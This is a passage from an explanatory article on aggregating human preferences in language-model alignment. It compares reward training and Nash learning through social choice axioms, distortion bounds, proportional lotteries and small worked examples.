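The equilibrium compares more favourably with the Borda count on another point, which Brandl and Brandt take from the economist Amartya Sen. A group can give each option a Borda score once and keep those scores when the list gets shorter. The scores then always form a ranking, but opinions of green affect the choice between red and blue even when green isn't available. If the group instead works out new scores for each list, opinions of green stop mattering once green is removed, but red wins when all three colours are listed and loses to blue when only those two are. A developer who reuses one reward model faces the first problem, and one who refits it for every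 list faces the second.

The equilibrium avoids both problems if lotteries count as options. An unbeaten lottery stays unbeaten when other options are removed, as long as the lottery itself is still available. The blend of budgets includes no part of proposal D, so the delegates could drop D without changing the result. In the loan example, dropping the full loan also removes every lottery that contains it, including the old equilibrium. The result can therefore change without breaking this rule, even though some people lose a fair chance of getting their second choice.

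### The axioms that single out each rule

Peyton Young showed in 1974 that the Borda count is the only deterministic rule with the first four properties in the table below. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Seedig, 2015) proves the corresponding result for the equilibrium, using consistency across groups, composition-consistency and a few background conditions. The paper doesn't assume that a Condorcet winner must win, but this follows from the other conditions.

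| Condition | What it requires | What it takes for granted | Who meets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrality between options | Renaming the options changes only the names in the result | No answer deserves a head start | Both |
| Faithfulness | A person who votes alone gets what she prefers | A preference for an option counts in its favour | Both |
| Cancellation | If every pairwise vote is a tie, all the options tie | Opposite preferences offset each other, whatever is at stake | Both |
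| Consistency across groups | An outcome that two groups both accept is acceptable to them together | It shouldn't matter how a developer divides up the annotators | Both |
| Condorcet-consistency | An option that beats every other wins outright | A bare majority in each contest is enough | Maximal lottery |
| Composition-consistency | Close variants of an option share its probability and leave the rest alone | An answer shouldn't gain or lose from having several versions | Maximal lottery |

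Some of these conditions look weak but still exclude rules that the others allow. *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* (Brandl and Brandt, 2026) restates the theorem for a finite number of voters and uses a very mild form of faithfulness, which requires only that a single person choosing between two options isn't certain to get the worse one. Without this condition, a rule could reverse everyone's ranking, compute the maximal lottery from the reversed rankings and still satisfy every other condition.

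Under both the Borda count and the equilibrium, two people with opposite preferences cancel out. This property, called cancellation, contains the strongest moral claim that the two rules share. In the college example, a poorer student who gains 10 units from hearing about the Pell Grant and a richer student who loses 1 cancel out because their preferences are opposite.

Consistency across groups makes people count in proportion to their numbers. Brandl and Brandt consider a version of the maximal lottery that cubes every margin before solving the game. This version still selects every Condorcet winner and treats variants of an option correctly, but it isn't consistent across groups. In the loan example, cubing the margins would raise the probability of a refusal from 57 to 88 per cent and cut that of half a loan from 14 to about 1 per cent. Majority rule alone doesn't exclude cubing, so a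 developer who wants to exclude it has to believe that a majority twice as large should have exactly twice the weight.

Both rules are consistent across groups, but they can disagree about the colour poll because they treat cycles differently. Suppose six more people join the five. Two rank red, blue, green, two rank blue, green, red, and two rank green, red, blue. Their rankings form a cycle in which every colour has the same position. When all eleven vote, red beats blue by 6 to 5 and green by 7 to 4, so the Condorcet winner changes from blue to red. Under the Borda count, each colour gains 6 points, so red stays ahead.

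A deterministic rule that always selects the Condorcet winner must return a three-way tie among the six, because their preferences favour no colour over the others. Blue is therefore one of the winners among the six, and it also wins among the five, so consistency requires it to be a winner among all eleven. But red is the Condorcet winner among the eleven. In 1978 Young and Arthur Levenglick proved in general that no deterministic rule that selects a set of winners can be both consistent across groups and Condorcet-consistent.

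The maximal lottery avoids this problem because it doesn't declare a tie among the six. The only outcome it selects for them is a lottery that gives each colour a third of the time. For the five, it selects only blue. The two groups have no outcome in common, so consistency doesn't restrict the result for the eleven. The Borda count reflects the view that people in a perfect cycle give no reason to prefer any colour and should have no effect on the result. Under the maximal lottery, their preferences still contain three majorities, which can tip a close contest in a larger electorate. A reader may fairly ask why six people who are perfectly balanced between the colours should be able to replace blue with red, but a supporter of majority rule can answer that four of the six prefer red to blue.

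Composition-consistency mainly protects against manipulation by whoever draws up the list of options. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig mention a central planner who changes the result by adding similar variants of an option or by dividing the electorate. No deterministic rule can block both methods, which is why the theorem uses lotteries. The theorem also assumes an unlimited supply of possible options. Brandl and Brandt report that when the supply is limited, other rules can satisfy its conditions, although the lotteries they select are still approximately maximal.

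Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer reach the maximal lottery another way, starting from people's reasons to vote. They prove that voting never lowers a group's own total, measured in +1s and −1s. Let p be the maximal lottery when everyone votes and q the maximal lottery when the group abstains. The group's total for p against q equals everyone's total minus the total of the others. Everyone's total is at least 0 because nothing beats p when everyone votes, and the others' total is at most 0 because nothing beats q among them. The group's total is therefore at least 0.

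Hervé Moulin proved in 1988 that a deterministic rule can't both select every Condorcet winner and ensure that people never gain by abstaining. A rule that uses lotteries can do both. Brandl and colleagues show that, among rules that depend only on the proportion of voters with each ranking, only the maximal lottery selects every Condorcet winner and meets a stronger condition of their own. For a developer, this means that a group of users can send in honest feedback without making the result worse for itself, at least by this measure. The group may still do better by lying. In the loan example, ten people moved half a loan from second place to first, and its probability fell. If they had reported their old ranking, they would have got half a loan more often and a refusal, their last choice, less often.

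### Whether the equilibrium is neutral

Both targets are neutral in the technical sense used in the table. The claim that the equilibrium favors no way of weighing people's interests goes further, and supporters of Nash learning have given several reasons that point toward it. Halpern and colleagues observe that a single reward puts all the comparisons on one ordered axis, so it imposes a ranking on the group even when the group's majorities form a cycle. The equilibrium does not impose a ranking in that case. Maura-Rivero and colleagues stress that maximal lotteries need little structure in people's preferences, because pairwise comparisons are enough. They also cite the link to Arrow's conditions.

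These arguments show that the equilibrium requires fewer assumptions about what is in people's heads, but the argument about cycles supports it only when cycles occur. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig cite a review of 37 empirical studies from 1955 to 2009, which concluded that majority cycles can occur but are probably not widespread. In political elections, the field those studies cover, most sets of preferences seem to have a Condorcet winner. When there is one, the equilibrium policy gives a single answer every time, as does a policy strongly optimised against a reward model, and the minority's disagreement does not affect how often each answer is given.

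An and Du regard every training objective as a collective decision rule, whether or not it uses a reward model, so they think no objective is neutral. They also cite Vincent Conitzer and colleagues, who argued in 2024 that disagreement between people is irreducible. If so, there is no single true preference to find, and developers have to choose a principled way to combine people's preferences. Maura-Rivero and colleagues don't dispute this, but they say that choosing any such rule means trading some properties for others, so it is essential to state which properties matter.

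The judgement in each target is easiest to see in its weights. In the colour poll, the equilibrium gives a blue supporter's preference for blue over red the same weight as a red supporter's opposite preference, and the Borda count gives it half. Neither weight was measured. A developer who drops the Borda count because nobody has measured the steps between ranks is still assigning sizes to people's preferences, by treating them all as equal.

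A supporter of the equilibrium can answer that a +1 is a vote, not an estimate of anyone's gain. This defence is better and fits the mathematics, since ordinary utilities can't produce those numbers for someone who ranks three options. But the equilibrium still isn't neutral, because the defence replaces a doubtful claim about welfare with a moral claim that people should have an equal say in each comparison, even when some have far more at stake. Many people accept this claim about elections, but it is less obvious for an assistant that advises students about money for college.

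Treating everyone equally doesn't by itself lead to majority rule. Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and gives her favourite, also counts everyone equally. It is consistent across groups, and adding variants of an option doesn't affect it, as long as only the variants' total probability matters. Brandl, Brandt and Seedig show that, among rules with this consistency and this resistance to variants, only the maximal lottery is also Condorcet-consistent. Since random dictatorship and the maximal lottery both treat people equally, a developer choosing between them has to decide on other grounds whether a majority should get everything or only its proportional share.

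*Rank Maximal Equal Contribution* (2017), a paper about another probabilistic rule, states a fairness standard under which each of n people should get at least 1/n of the highest expected utility she could get from any outcome. The maximal lottery doesn't always meet this standard. If hearing about the grant is worth 10 to a poorer student and not hearing about it is worth 0, an assistant that never mentions it gives her 0. A reward model with a high enough β also fails the standard in this example, so the example counts against both targets.

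Even with full knowledge of people's utilities, we would still have to choose how to combine them. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer that is worth 2 to everyone with one that is worth 3 to half the people and 1 to the rest. The totals and votes are tied. Nash welfare, which multiplies people's utilities and is unrelated to Nash learning, is higher for the first answer because it divides the same total equally. If 60% of people instead get 3 from the second answer and 40% get 1, the second answer has the higher total and wins under both the Borda count and the equilibrium, but Nash welfare is still higher for the first.

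Developers also don't have to adopt either rule in its pure form. An and Du describe work on training losses that imitate different voting rules, including rules that select Condorcet winners, and note that a weighted sum of such losses can produce something in between. They list it as an open problem who should set the weights and how the people affected could see and contest the choice.

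## How much average benefit each target can lose

Very different utilities can produce the same colour poll result. The two red supporters might each value red 0.9 more than blue, while the three blue supporters each value blue only 0.2 more than red. Alternatively, the gap might be 0.3 for each red supporter and 0.9 for each blue supporter.

| | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| First set: two red supporters | 1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
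| First set: three blue supporters | 0.8 | 1 | 0 |
| First set: average | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Second set: two red supporters | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Second set: three blue supporters | 0.1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second set: average | 0.46 | 0.88 | 0.34 |

If each person always picks the colour she values more, both sets produce the same votes, so the Borda count selects red for both and the equilibrium selects blue for both. Red gives the best average benefit in the first set, where always answering blue achieves 73 per cent of the best possible average. Blue gives the best average in the second set, where always answering red achieves 52 per cent.

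### Noisy choices

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how large such losses can become. In their model, every utility lies between 0 and 1, and a person with utilities u picks x over y with probability σ(β · (u(x) − u(y))). Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model with her own utilities. Here β measures how sharply people's choices respond to a difference in utility, and it is unrelated to the β that developers set to control the KL penalty. With β = 5, someone who values two answers at 1 and 0 picks the better one 99.3 per cent of the time, and someone whose utilities differ by 0.2 does so 73 per cent of the time.

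Distortion is the best achievable average utility divided by the average utility that a rule achieves, in the worst case over all populations. The analysis assumes an unlimited number of comparisons. A distortion of 1 means that the rule loses nothing, and a distortion of 2 means that it can lose half the achievable average.

This noise helps because people who care little often pick the answer they like less. With β = 5 and the first set of utilities, the blue supporters pick red over blue 27 per cent of the time, while the red supporters hardly ever pick blue. Red now beats blue by 56 to 44. With the second set, blue beats red by 67 to 33. Both targets then select the best colour in each case.

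Both targets can still miss the best answer because σ flattens out as the gap in utility grows. A gap of 1 is five times as large as a gap of 0.2, but with β = 5 it moves the probability of choosing x only about twice as far from one half. Strong preferences therefore count for less than they should, as they did for the students who needed the grant. If the probability rose in a straight line with the gap, the margin between two answers would be proportional to the difference in their average utilities, and both targets would always select the best answer.

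### Deriving the bound for the equilibrium

Gölz and colleagues trap the curve between straight lines. Let t = u(x) − u(y) be one person's gap. When t is positive, σ(βt) lies below the tangent to the curve at zero, so

σ(βt) − ½ ≤ βt/4.

When t is negative, the curve lies below the chord that joins its values at −β and 0, so

σ(βt) − ½ ≤ ℓβt, where ℓ = (σ(β) − ½)/β.

The chord is flatter than the tangent, so ℓ is at most ¼. Since utilities are never negative, both cases imply

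σ(βt) − ½ ≤ β · (u(x)/4 − ℓ · u(y)).

The right-hand side is linear in the utilities, so it can be averaged over the whole population. If U(x) is the average utility of x, then

P(x,y) − ½ ≤ β · (U(x)/4 − ℓ · U(y)).

This is the linearisation lemma. The same inequality holds for two policies, with x drawn from one and y from the other.

The rest takes one step. No policy beats the equilibrium on average, so the equilibrium wins at least half the time against the policy with the highest average utility. With the equilibrium in the place of x and the best policy in the place of y, the left-hand side is at least 0. Hence U(equilibrium)/4 ≥ ℓ · U(best), and the distortion is at most

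D(β) = 1/(4ℓ) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

D(β) is the ratio of the curve's steepest slope to its average slope over the range that matters. This ratio is close to 1 for small β, where the curve is almost straight, and close to β/2 for large β.

### Two bounds for the Borda count

Gölz and colleagues have to use the lemma twice to bound the loss from always choosing the Borda winner, as strongly optimised reward training would. The Borda winner has a score of at least one half, so the average utility of the answers it was compared with is at most D(β) times its own. Comparing its score with the best answer's introduces a second factor of D(β), so the distortion is at most D(β)².

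They also construct populations in which the Borda count does worse than the equilibrium ever can. The table gives the resulting range for several values of β. Its first column of percentages shows how often someone picks an answer worth 1 to her over one worth 0.

| β | Picks the better answer | Equilibrium, worst case | Borda, at least | Borda, at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.12 | 1.17 |
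| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.45 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 3.48 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 8.03 | 25.0 |

As β grows, the lower bound on Borda's worst case approaches β, which is about twice the worst case for the equilibrium. Borda's true worst case lies between the last two columns.

The construction behind the lower bound shows how Borda can choose an answer with much lower average value. Suppose β = 5 and there are three answers, a, b and c. About 2.5 per cent of people value b at 1, a at 0.58 and c at 0. Another 1.9 per cent value a at 1, b at 0 and c at 0.01. Everyone else values c at slightly over 0.01 and the other two at 0. Answer a ties with b, and c beats b very narrowly. If annotators see nearly every answer next to b, the Borda scores depend mostly on these comparisons, and c comes first. But a is worth about 3.5 times as much as c on average, and it beats c head to head by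 50.9 to 49.1, so the equilibrium never chooses c. If annotators saw all three answers equally often, a would win the Borda count too.

### A minority that no rule can find

Some loss is unavoidable when each person makes only one comparison. Suppose there are a hundred answers, β = 5, and 19.9 per cent of people value answer a at 1 and all the others at 0. Everyone else values a at 0 and all the others at 0.1. The difference in value between a and any other answer is ten times as large for the minority as for the majority, but it moves the minority's choice probability only about four times as far from one half. Since the majority is about four times as numerous, the two effects cancel and every pair of answers ties.

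Answer a is worth 0.20 on average, and each of the others is worth 0.08. But the data consist of fair coin flips, however many people take part. Renaming the answers would produce the same data, so no rule can do better than guessing, and a guess picks one of the other answers 99 times in 100. Gölz and colleagues show that the loss approaches D(β) as the majority's preference becomes weaker and the list of answers longer. When each person makes one comparison, therefore, no rule can have a lower worst-case loss than the equilibrium.

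With two or more comparisons per person, a more sophisticated rule might identify answer a, because the same people keep choosing it. The lower bound still applies to any rule that gives a Condorcet loser (an answer that loses every head-to-head vote) a probability of at most one divided by the number of answers. Both the Borda count and the maximal lottery meet this condition. The proof makes the majority care very slightly more, so that a narrowly loses to every other answer while remaining about two and a half times as valuable. A developer who wants the highest average utility must therefore be willing to train a model to give an answer that a majority rejects in every comparison, which many supporters of majority rule would refuse to do.

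### When the policy has to stay near the reference policy

Gölz and colleagues model the KL penalty as a fixed limit on divergence from the reference policy, and compare each trained policy with the best policy within that limit.

The bound for the equilibrium does not change when both players must stay inside the limit, because the best policy there is still a possible opponent. The same derivation works for any limit that allows mixtures of permitted policies. Halpern and colleagues note that the guarantee also covers the usual version of Nash learning, which uses a KL penalty instead of a fixed limit. The benchmark is then the best policy that has moved no further from the reference policy than the trained one has. A heavy penalty therefore lowers the benchmark as well as the performance, and a policy identical to the reference policy would score a perfect 1.

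Reward training has no such protection. In another example with three answers, β = 5. A minority of 6.3 per cent values b at 1 and the other two at 0. The majority values c at 1, a at 0.2 and b at 0. The average value of a is 0.19 and that of b is 0.06, and a wins 69 per cent of its comparisons with b. But if c makes up 95 per cent of the answers that annotators see, they compare a and b almost entirely with c. Answer b wins 6.9 per cent of its comparisons with c, because of the minority, and a wins 4.8 per cent, so the reward model ranks b above a.

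This would be harmless if the policy could choose c, which has by far the highest reward. But suppose the reference policy writes a and b about half the time each and c almost never. A limit of log 2 on the KL divergence then lets the policy switch almost entirely to either a or b, but not make c common. Reward training settles on b, which is worth a third as much as a.

The loss grows exponentially with β if, as β rises, the minority shrinks at the right rate and annotators see c more often. In this family of examples, the ratio between a and b is e^β/(10β), which is about 3 for β = 5, 220 for β = 10 and 2.4 million for β = 20. Direct Preference Optimization has the same problem, since Gölz and colleagues prove that it is equivalent to reward training in their model.

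However, the proof needs a reference policy that writes c with probability below e^(−2e^β), which is less than one in 10^128 for β = 5. If instead β = 10 and the reference policy writes c once in a million answers, the same limit lets the trained policy write c about 6 or 7 per cent of the time. Reward training does so because c has such a high reward, and the loss falls from a factor of 220 to about 1.3.

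Gölz and colleagues say that their example relies on a large difference between the comparison distribution and the reference policy. They leave open what happens when the two are the same. This is a natural case because developers often ask people to compare answers from the reference model. For this case, they know only that the worst loss is at least about β.

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, study this question for a version of reward training that clips rewards to a set range. They conclude that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch and is not inherent in reward training. In what they call a representative regime, the distortion is of order βB, up to logarithmic factors. B is an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its probability under the reference policy. When the two distributions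 match, the distortion is at most a constant times β. The paper's plain-language summary describes the loss from a mismatch as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

The two results are compatible because B grows exponentially with β in the exponential example. Together they show that when the distributions match, the equilibrium's advantage is only a constant factor, since both targets have a worst case proportional to β. The mismatch could be large for a developer who reuses comparisons between other models' answers, and the equilibrium's guarantee would then matter more.

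The bounds for Borda assume that developers draw the two answers in each pair independently. Gölz and colleagues prove that if certain answers tend to appear together, the distortion of reward training can be unbounded even for a fixed β, while the bound for the equilibrium still holds. They apply this to Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that fits a Bradley-Terry model to users' votes between language models. Chatbot Arena shows new and highly ranked models more often than others, so its top model could in principle be far less useful on average than another on the list, though Gölz and colleagues don't show that this has happened.

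### What the worst case depends on

These results favour the equilibrium by a utilitarian standard, which is surprising for a rule that gives each person one vote per pair. But they don't show that it produces a higher average in any particular population. With the first set of utilities behind the colour poll and β set to 10, choices become sharp enough for blue to beat red by 53 to 47. Blue also beats green, so the equilibrium always chooses blue. With equal numbers of each comparison, the reward model still favours red. Red is worth 0.88 on average and blue 0.64, so the equilibrium does worse here despite its better guarantee. Nobody knows how often real disagreements resemble this case rather than the ones in the proofs.

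Distortion is a ratio, so it also depends on what counts as zero benefit. If every answer were worth at least 0.5 to everyone, a policy that chose at random would achieve at least half the best possible average, and no distortion could exceed 2. The large ratios come from populations in which most answers are worth almost nothing to almost everyone. In the example with a hundred answers, the average loss from missing answer a is 0.12. If the majority's preference is ten times weaker and the minority's share is reduced to keep the ties, the ratio rises slightly but the average loss falls to 0.015. A developer who worries about the amount of benefit lost rather than the proportion might rank the two targets differently.

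The guarantee depends even more on the assumed model of how people choose. Gölz and colleagues suggest that if people pick an answer worth 0 over an answer worth 1 about once in a hundred times, β is about 4.6 and the bound for the equilibrium is 2.34, which they consider quite reasonable. If people made that mistake once in ten thousand times, β would be 9.2 and the bound 4.6. The guarantee gets weaker as people become more reliable because the frequency of their mistakes reveals how much they care.

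Without noise in people's choices, the guarantee disappears. Suppose two people value red at 1 and blue at 0, while three value blue at 0.001 and red at 0, and each always picks her favourite. Both targets select blue, although red is worth about 667 times as much on average, and the ratio grows without limit as the value the three place on blue approaches zero. Gölz and colleagues cite a 2006 result by Procaccia and Rosenschein that the Borda count and every Condorcet-consistent rule have infinite distortion when choices are noiseless. They add that the best deterministic rule by this measure is plurality, which counts only first choices and is recommended by few social choice theorists. They take this as a sign that the older, noiseless framework is too pessimistic to be a good guide. The case for the equilibrium therefore depends on the assumption that people with mild preferences sometimes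 pick the option they like less. Someone who mildly prefers short answers but picks the shorter one every time would look like someone who cares a great deal.

Another way to get finite bounds is to treat utilities as distances, so that people value answers close to their own position. Many voting rules then have constant distortion. But Gölz and colleagues point out that this assumption forces people's tastes to resemble each other. If a poorer student values both general advice and information about the Pell Grant, a richer student who values the general advice would have to value the grant information too, which rules out the conflict in the college example.

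The bounds apply to unlimited data. Limited data adds an error that shrinks roughly with the square root of the number of people but is larger when some answers rarely appear.

### Asking each person for more

If people each made many comparisons, a developer could estimate each person's utilities separately, apart from an arbitrary zero point, and choose the answer with the highest average utility. In the model of Gölz and colleagues, this would reduce the distortion to 1. The practical question is how little extra information would be enough.

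Halpern and colleagues point out that one comparison per person can't distinguish general indifference from two equal camps with strong feelings. A second comparison helps because people who feel strongly choose more consistently than people who are indifferent. In the example with a hundred answers, suppose each person compares a with two of the others, and her two choices are independent given her utilities. She picks a both times with probability 31 per cent, compared with 25 per cent if everyone flipped coins, so a stands out as unusual.

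Two comparisons per person don't show whether a is unusually good or bad. Suppose instead that the minority values every answer except a at 1, and the majority values only a, at 0.1. Now a is the worst answer, but the pairs of choices have the same distribution as before. A third comparison distinguishes the two cases. In the original example, 24 per cent of people pick a all three times and 19 per cent never pick it, while in the reversed example these figures swap. Halpern and colleagues' positive result for two comparisons assumes that utilities are linear in known features of the answers, and its other conditions must exclude cases like this one.

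Interpreting best-of-three choices and response times also requires assumptions about how people behave. For example, someone who decides instantly may just read faster. But unlike one comparison per person, these data could support objectives other than average utility, such as Nash welfare.

Knowing everyone's utilities would also show who bears the losses, whereas distortion measures only the average. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, start from separate utility estimates for each person and describe a model by how it changes each person's welfare compared with choosing at random between two answers. If utilities are linear in known features, as they assume, a developer can maximise average welfare by linear optimisation and can also limit how much anyone may lose.

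In the college example, if the assistant always mentions the grant, each poorer student gains 5 units relative to a random choice and each richer student loses 0.5, for an average gain of 0.6. If the developer decides that nobody may lose more than 0.2, the assistant mentions the grant 70 per cent of the time, the poorer students gain 2 and the average gain is 0.24. Both the equilibrium and a strongly optimised reward model omit the grant, for an average loss of 0.6 relative to a random choice.

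When a developer infers utilities from noisy choices, a person who chooses more consistently appears to have larger utilities. An attentive annotator would therefore count for more than a tired one with the same needs, unless the developer puts everyone on a common scale. Choosing that scale means deciding how much each person's gains count, which more comparison data can't determine.

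## A population split 51 to 49

Suppose a woman asks a model to write a message thanking her manager for a reference. The model has three possible answers: a formal message, a casual one and a compromise between them. Of a hundred people, 51 rank the formal message first, the compromise second and the casual message last. The other 49 rank them in reverse, so people split 51 to 49 on every pair of answers.

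| | Win rates against the other two | Borda score | Ranked first by | Ranked last by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.51 and 0.51 | 0.51 | 51 | 49 |
| Compromise | 0.49 and 0.51 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Casual | 0.49 and 0.49 | 0.49 | 49 | 51 |

The formal message is the Condorcet winner, so the maximal lottery selects it every time. It also has the highest Borda score, so a reward model with a high enough β leads to the same policy. Under either target, 49 people get their last choice every time.

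Here the Borda count ranks the larger group's favourite above the compromise, although, as Halpern and colleagues say, it usually favours broadly acceptable answers. It places the compromise halfway between each person's best and worst answers, so the compromise scores 0.50 whatever the sizes of the two groups, and the larger group's favourite always scores more.

The fitted rewards are only 0.05 for the formal message, 0.03 for the compromise and 0 for the casual one. If the reference policy writes all three equally often, β has to be about 170 for the formal message to get 99 per cent of the probability. With β = 5 it gets 38 per cent. A KL penalty can therefore keep the model writing casual messages, but how often it writes them then depends mostly on the reference policy and hardly at all on the 49 people who want them.

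### When the same people keep losing

Someone who loses on one prompt may win on the next. Suppose the model answers a hundred prompts, each with a 51 to 49 split. If people's positions on different prompts are unrelated, most people get their first choice between 41 and 61 times. If the same 49 people prefer a casual tone every time, they never get their first choice and the other 51 always do. The win rates on each prompt are the same in both cases, so neither target's answers change. A developer would need a record of who made each choice to notice a persistent minority.

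Mixing, which Liu and colleagues expect to preserve minority preferences, doesn't do so in a split between two camps. They show that, if no two answers tie, a mixed equilibrium contains at least three answers, so it can't divide its probability between just the two camps' favourites, however close the vote.

In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) object to both targets for this reason and because a few people can reverse the result. If two of the 51 people changed sides, the model would switch from always writing formally to always writing casually.

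### A lottery that follows population shares

Random dictatorship, which picks a person at random and outputs their favourite response, would produce the formal message 51 per cent of the time and the casual one 49 per cent. The persistent minority would get its first choice on about half of the prompts.

This lottery does not always choose the Condorcet winner, the formal message, which beats the lottery by an average margin of only 0.01. Kim and colleagues use a case with just two answers to prove that no proportional rule can be Condorcet-consistent. A Condorcet-consistent rule must give the majority's favourite all the probability, which leaves none for the minority's.

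Nash learning might seem able to produce such a lottery with a different payoff. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Fundamental Limits of Game-Theoretic LLM Alignment*, replace the win rate P(a,b) with Ψ(P(a,b)), where Ψ is any function the developer likes. They assume that no two answers tie, and prove that the equilibrium selects every Condorcet winner exactly when

Ψ(t) ≥ Ψ(½) for t above ½, and Ψ(t) < Ψ(½) for t below ½.

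Many payoffs meet this condition, including the log-odds log(t/(1 − t)) and a score of 1 for any majority and 0 for any minority. With any of them, the model still always writes the formal message.

Shi and colleagues regard this as robustness, because a preference model's errors do no harm as long as each estimate stays on the correct side of one half. That condition is hard to meet in a 51 to 49 split. With 1,000 comparisons of the formal and casual messages, the estimate falls on the wrong side about a quarter of the time. If those were the only two answers, such an error would make the trained model always write the one that the majority likes less.

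They also consider preference matching, which requires the policy to equal a target that reflects the full spread of people's preferences. They prove that no smooth payoff learnable from pairwise preferences guarantees a unique equilibrium equal to such a target, even if people's choices follow the Bradley-Terry model exactly. Reward training can sometimes produce a matching policy. In the college example with β = 1, the share of answers that mentioned the grant equalled the share of students who wanted it mentioned, though the two shares are no longer equal at a higher β.

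### Estimating the shares from win rates

Random dictatorship depends on how many people rank each answer first, which win rates don't show. Suppose that in a different group of a hundred people, two rank the messages formal, compromise, casual; 49 rank them compromise, formal, casual; and 49 rank them casual, formal, compromise. Every win rate is the same as before, but only two people now rank the formal message first.

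Kim and colleagues therefore use an upper bound on the share of people who rank each answer first. Everyone who ranks an answer first prefers it to each of the others, so this share can't exceed the answer's lowest win rate. They call this bound u, and their method gives each answer a probability proportional to its u.

| | u | Kim and colleagues' method | Random dictatorship, original people | Random dictatorship, other people |
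|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal | 0.51 | 34% | 51% | 2% |
| Compromise | 0.49 | 33% | 0% | 49% |
| Casual | 0.49 | 33% | 49% | 49% |

The method has to return the same policy for both populations because their win rates are the same. In the original population, the compromise gets a third of the probability although nobody ranks it first. If the list contained only the formal and casual messages, the bounds would equal the true shares and the result would be exactly proportional to them.

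### The axioms and the room for lying

Kim and colleagues' main axiom, population-proportional alignment, requires an answer's probability to be at least α times the share of people who rank it first, where α is above zero and may depend on the population. Their method guarantees an α of 1 divided by the sum of the u values. Here α is 1/1.49, or 0.67, so the probability of each camp's favourite is at least two thirds of that camp's share of the population.

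A method that uses only win rates can guarantee little when there are many answers. If every pair ties, the win rates don't distinguish between the answers, yet half the people may rank one answer first and the other half rank it last. With M answers, an even lottery gives that answer probability 1/M when its share is ½, so the best α that a method can guarantee for every population is 2/M.

A second axiom, population-bounded manipulability, limits how much people with the same favourite can raise its probability by lying. Under Kim and colleagues' method, a group that makes up a share w of the population can raise it to at most (1 + w)/2. Both standard targets fail this axiom and the first one, no matter how weak the required limits are.

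Kim and colleagues show how badly misreported preferences can distort the equilibrium. In their example, three groups each have their own favourite answer and are evenly split over the other two. The first group is one percentage point larger than a third of the population, the second is one point smaller, and the third is exactly a third. If everyone reports honestly, the equilibrium always gives the first group's favourite. If everyone in the third group instead claims to prefer the second group's favourite to the first's, the majorities form a cycle, and the equilibrium gives the third group's own favourite 94 per cent of the time, up from zero.

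Annotators can still gain by lying under the proportional method, but lying achieves less. If the 49 people who like casual messages claim to rank the compromise last, everyone appears to prefer the formal message to the compromise, so the compromise's u falls to zero. The casual message then rises from 33 to 49 per cent and the formal message from 34 to 51, so the other camp has the same incentive to lie. Each side gains if it values the compromise at less than about halfway between its worst and best answers. Strategic annotators would turn the method into random dictatorship and eliminate the compromise.

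The method also satisfies two older axioms. If everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer gets at least as much probability. Raising an answer in someone's ranking never lowers its probability, whereas the equilibrium violated this axiom in the loan example.

### Between proportionality and the Condorcet winner

Since no rule can be both proportional and Condorcet-consistent, Kim and colleagues add a setting that moves between the two. Each answer's probability becomes proportional to

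u · e^(bu).

(The paper's symbol for this setting is β, but b avoids confusion with the other two uses of that letter.) Setting b = 0 gives the original method. As b grows, the policy concentrates on the answer with the highest u, which is the Condorcet winner if there is one.

A middle value of b treats narrow and wide majorities differently. With b = 5, the formal message gets 37 per cent. If people split 80 to 20 between just two answers, the majority's favourite would get 99 per cent. A developer who wants to protect minorities only in close contests might welcome this, but a persistent minority of 20 per cent would be almost as badly off as under majority rule.

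The researchers tested the method on rankings of 20 films by 1,297 people, drawing 100,000 pairwise comparisons in each of 50 runs. They then trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, a small open model from Alibaba, on two kinds of data. One was an artificial poll in which 1,000 simulated people ranked ten colours, and the other was a public set of 52,000 prompts for which OpenAI's GPT-4.1 chose between answers that differed in expertise or style. The table shows the win rate against a random film or the untrained model, and α, the lowest ratio of any answer's probability to its population share.

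| Task | Method | Win rate | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| Films | Reward model | 77.8% | 0 |
| Films | Equilibrium | 77.1% | 0 |
| Films | Proportional, b = 0 | 59.9% | 0.49 |
| Colours | DPO | 85.7% | 0.00 |
| Colours | Proportional, b = 0 | 61.6% | 0.09 |
| Expertise | DPO | 77.0% | 0.13 |
| Expertise | Proportional, b = 0 | 76.1% | 0.14 |
| Style | DPO | 84.8% | 0.38 |
| Style | Proportional, b = 0 | 84.0% | 0.50 |

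In the film experiment, a proportional policy lost 18 percentage points of win rate. However, an average win rate against randomly chosen films is a Borda score, so this measure favours the reward model by construction. A group could also raise the probability of its favourite film by lying. The average gain was 6.1 percentage points under the reward model, 1.2 under the equilibrium and less than 0.1 under the new method with b = 1.

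The evidence from language models is weaker. An α of 0.09 means that at least one colour appeared less than a tenth as often as it should have, given its share of supporters. For rankings of 20 options generated in the same way, the exact rule guarantees an average α of 0.34, so most of the shortfall probably comes from training. On expertise, DPO was nearly as proportional as the new method. Kim and colleagues attribute the small difference to noise from GPT-4.1, which also sorted the trained model's answers into groups. They call their results initial evidence that the method scales.

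### Offering several answers

If the model writes more than one message, the woman can choose for herself. Cai and Zheng (2026), in *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, study policies that draw k answers and let the user pick. They score a policy by the share of users who like at least one of the k answers as much as a rival answer. The rival is whichever answer makes that share smallest. The highest share that can be guaranteed for every population is k/(k + 1), which is a half for one answer, two thirds for two and 90 per cent for nine.

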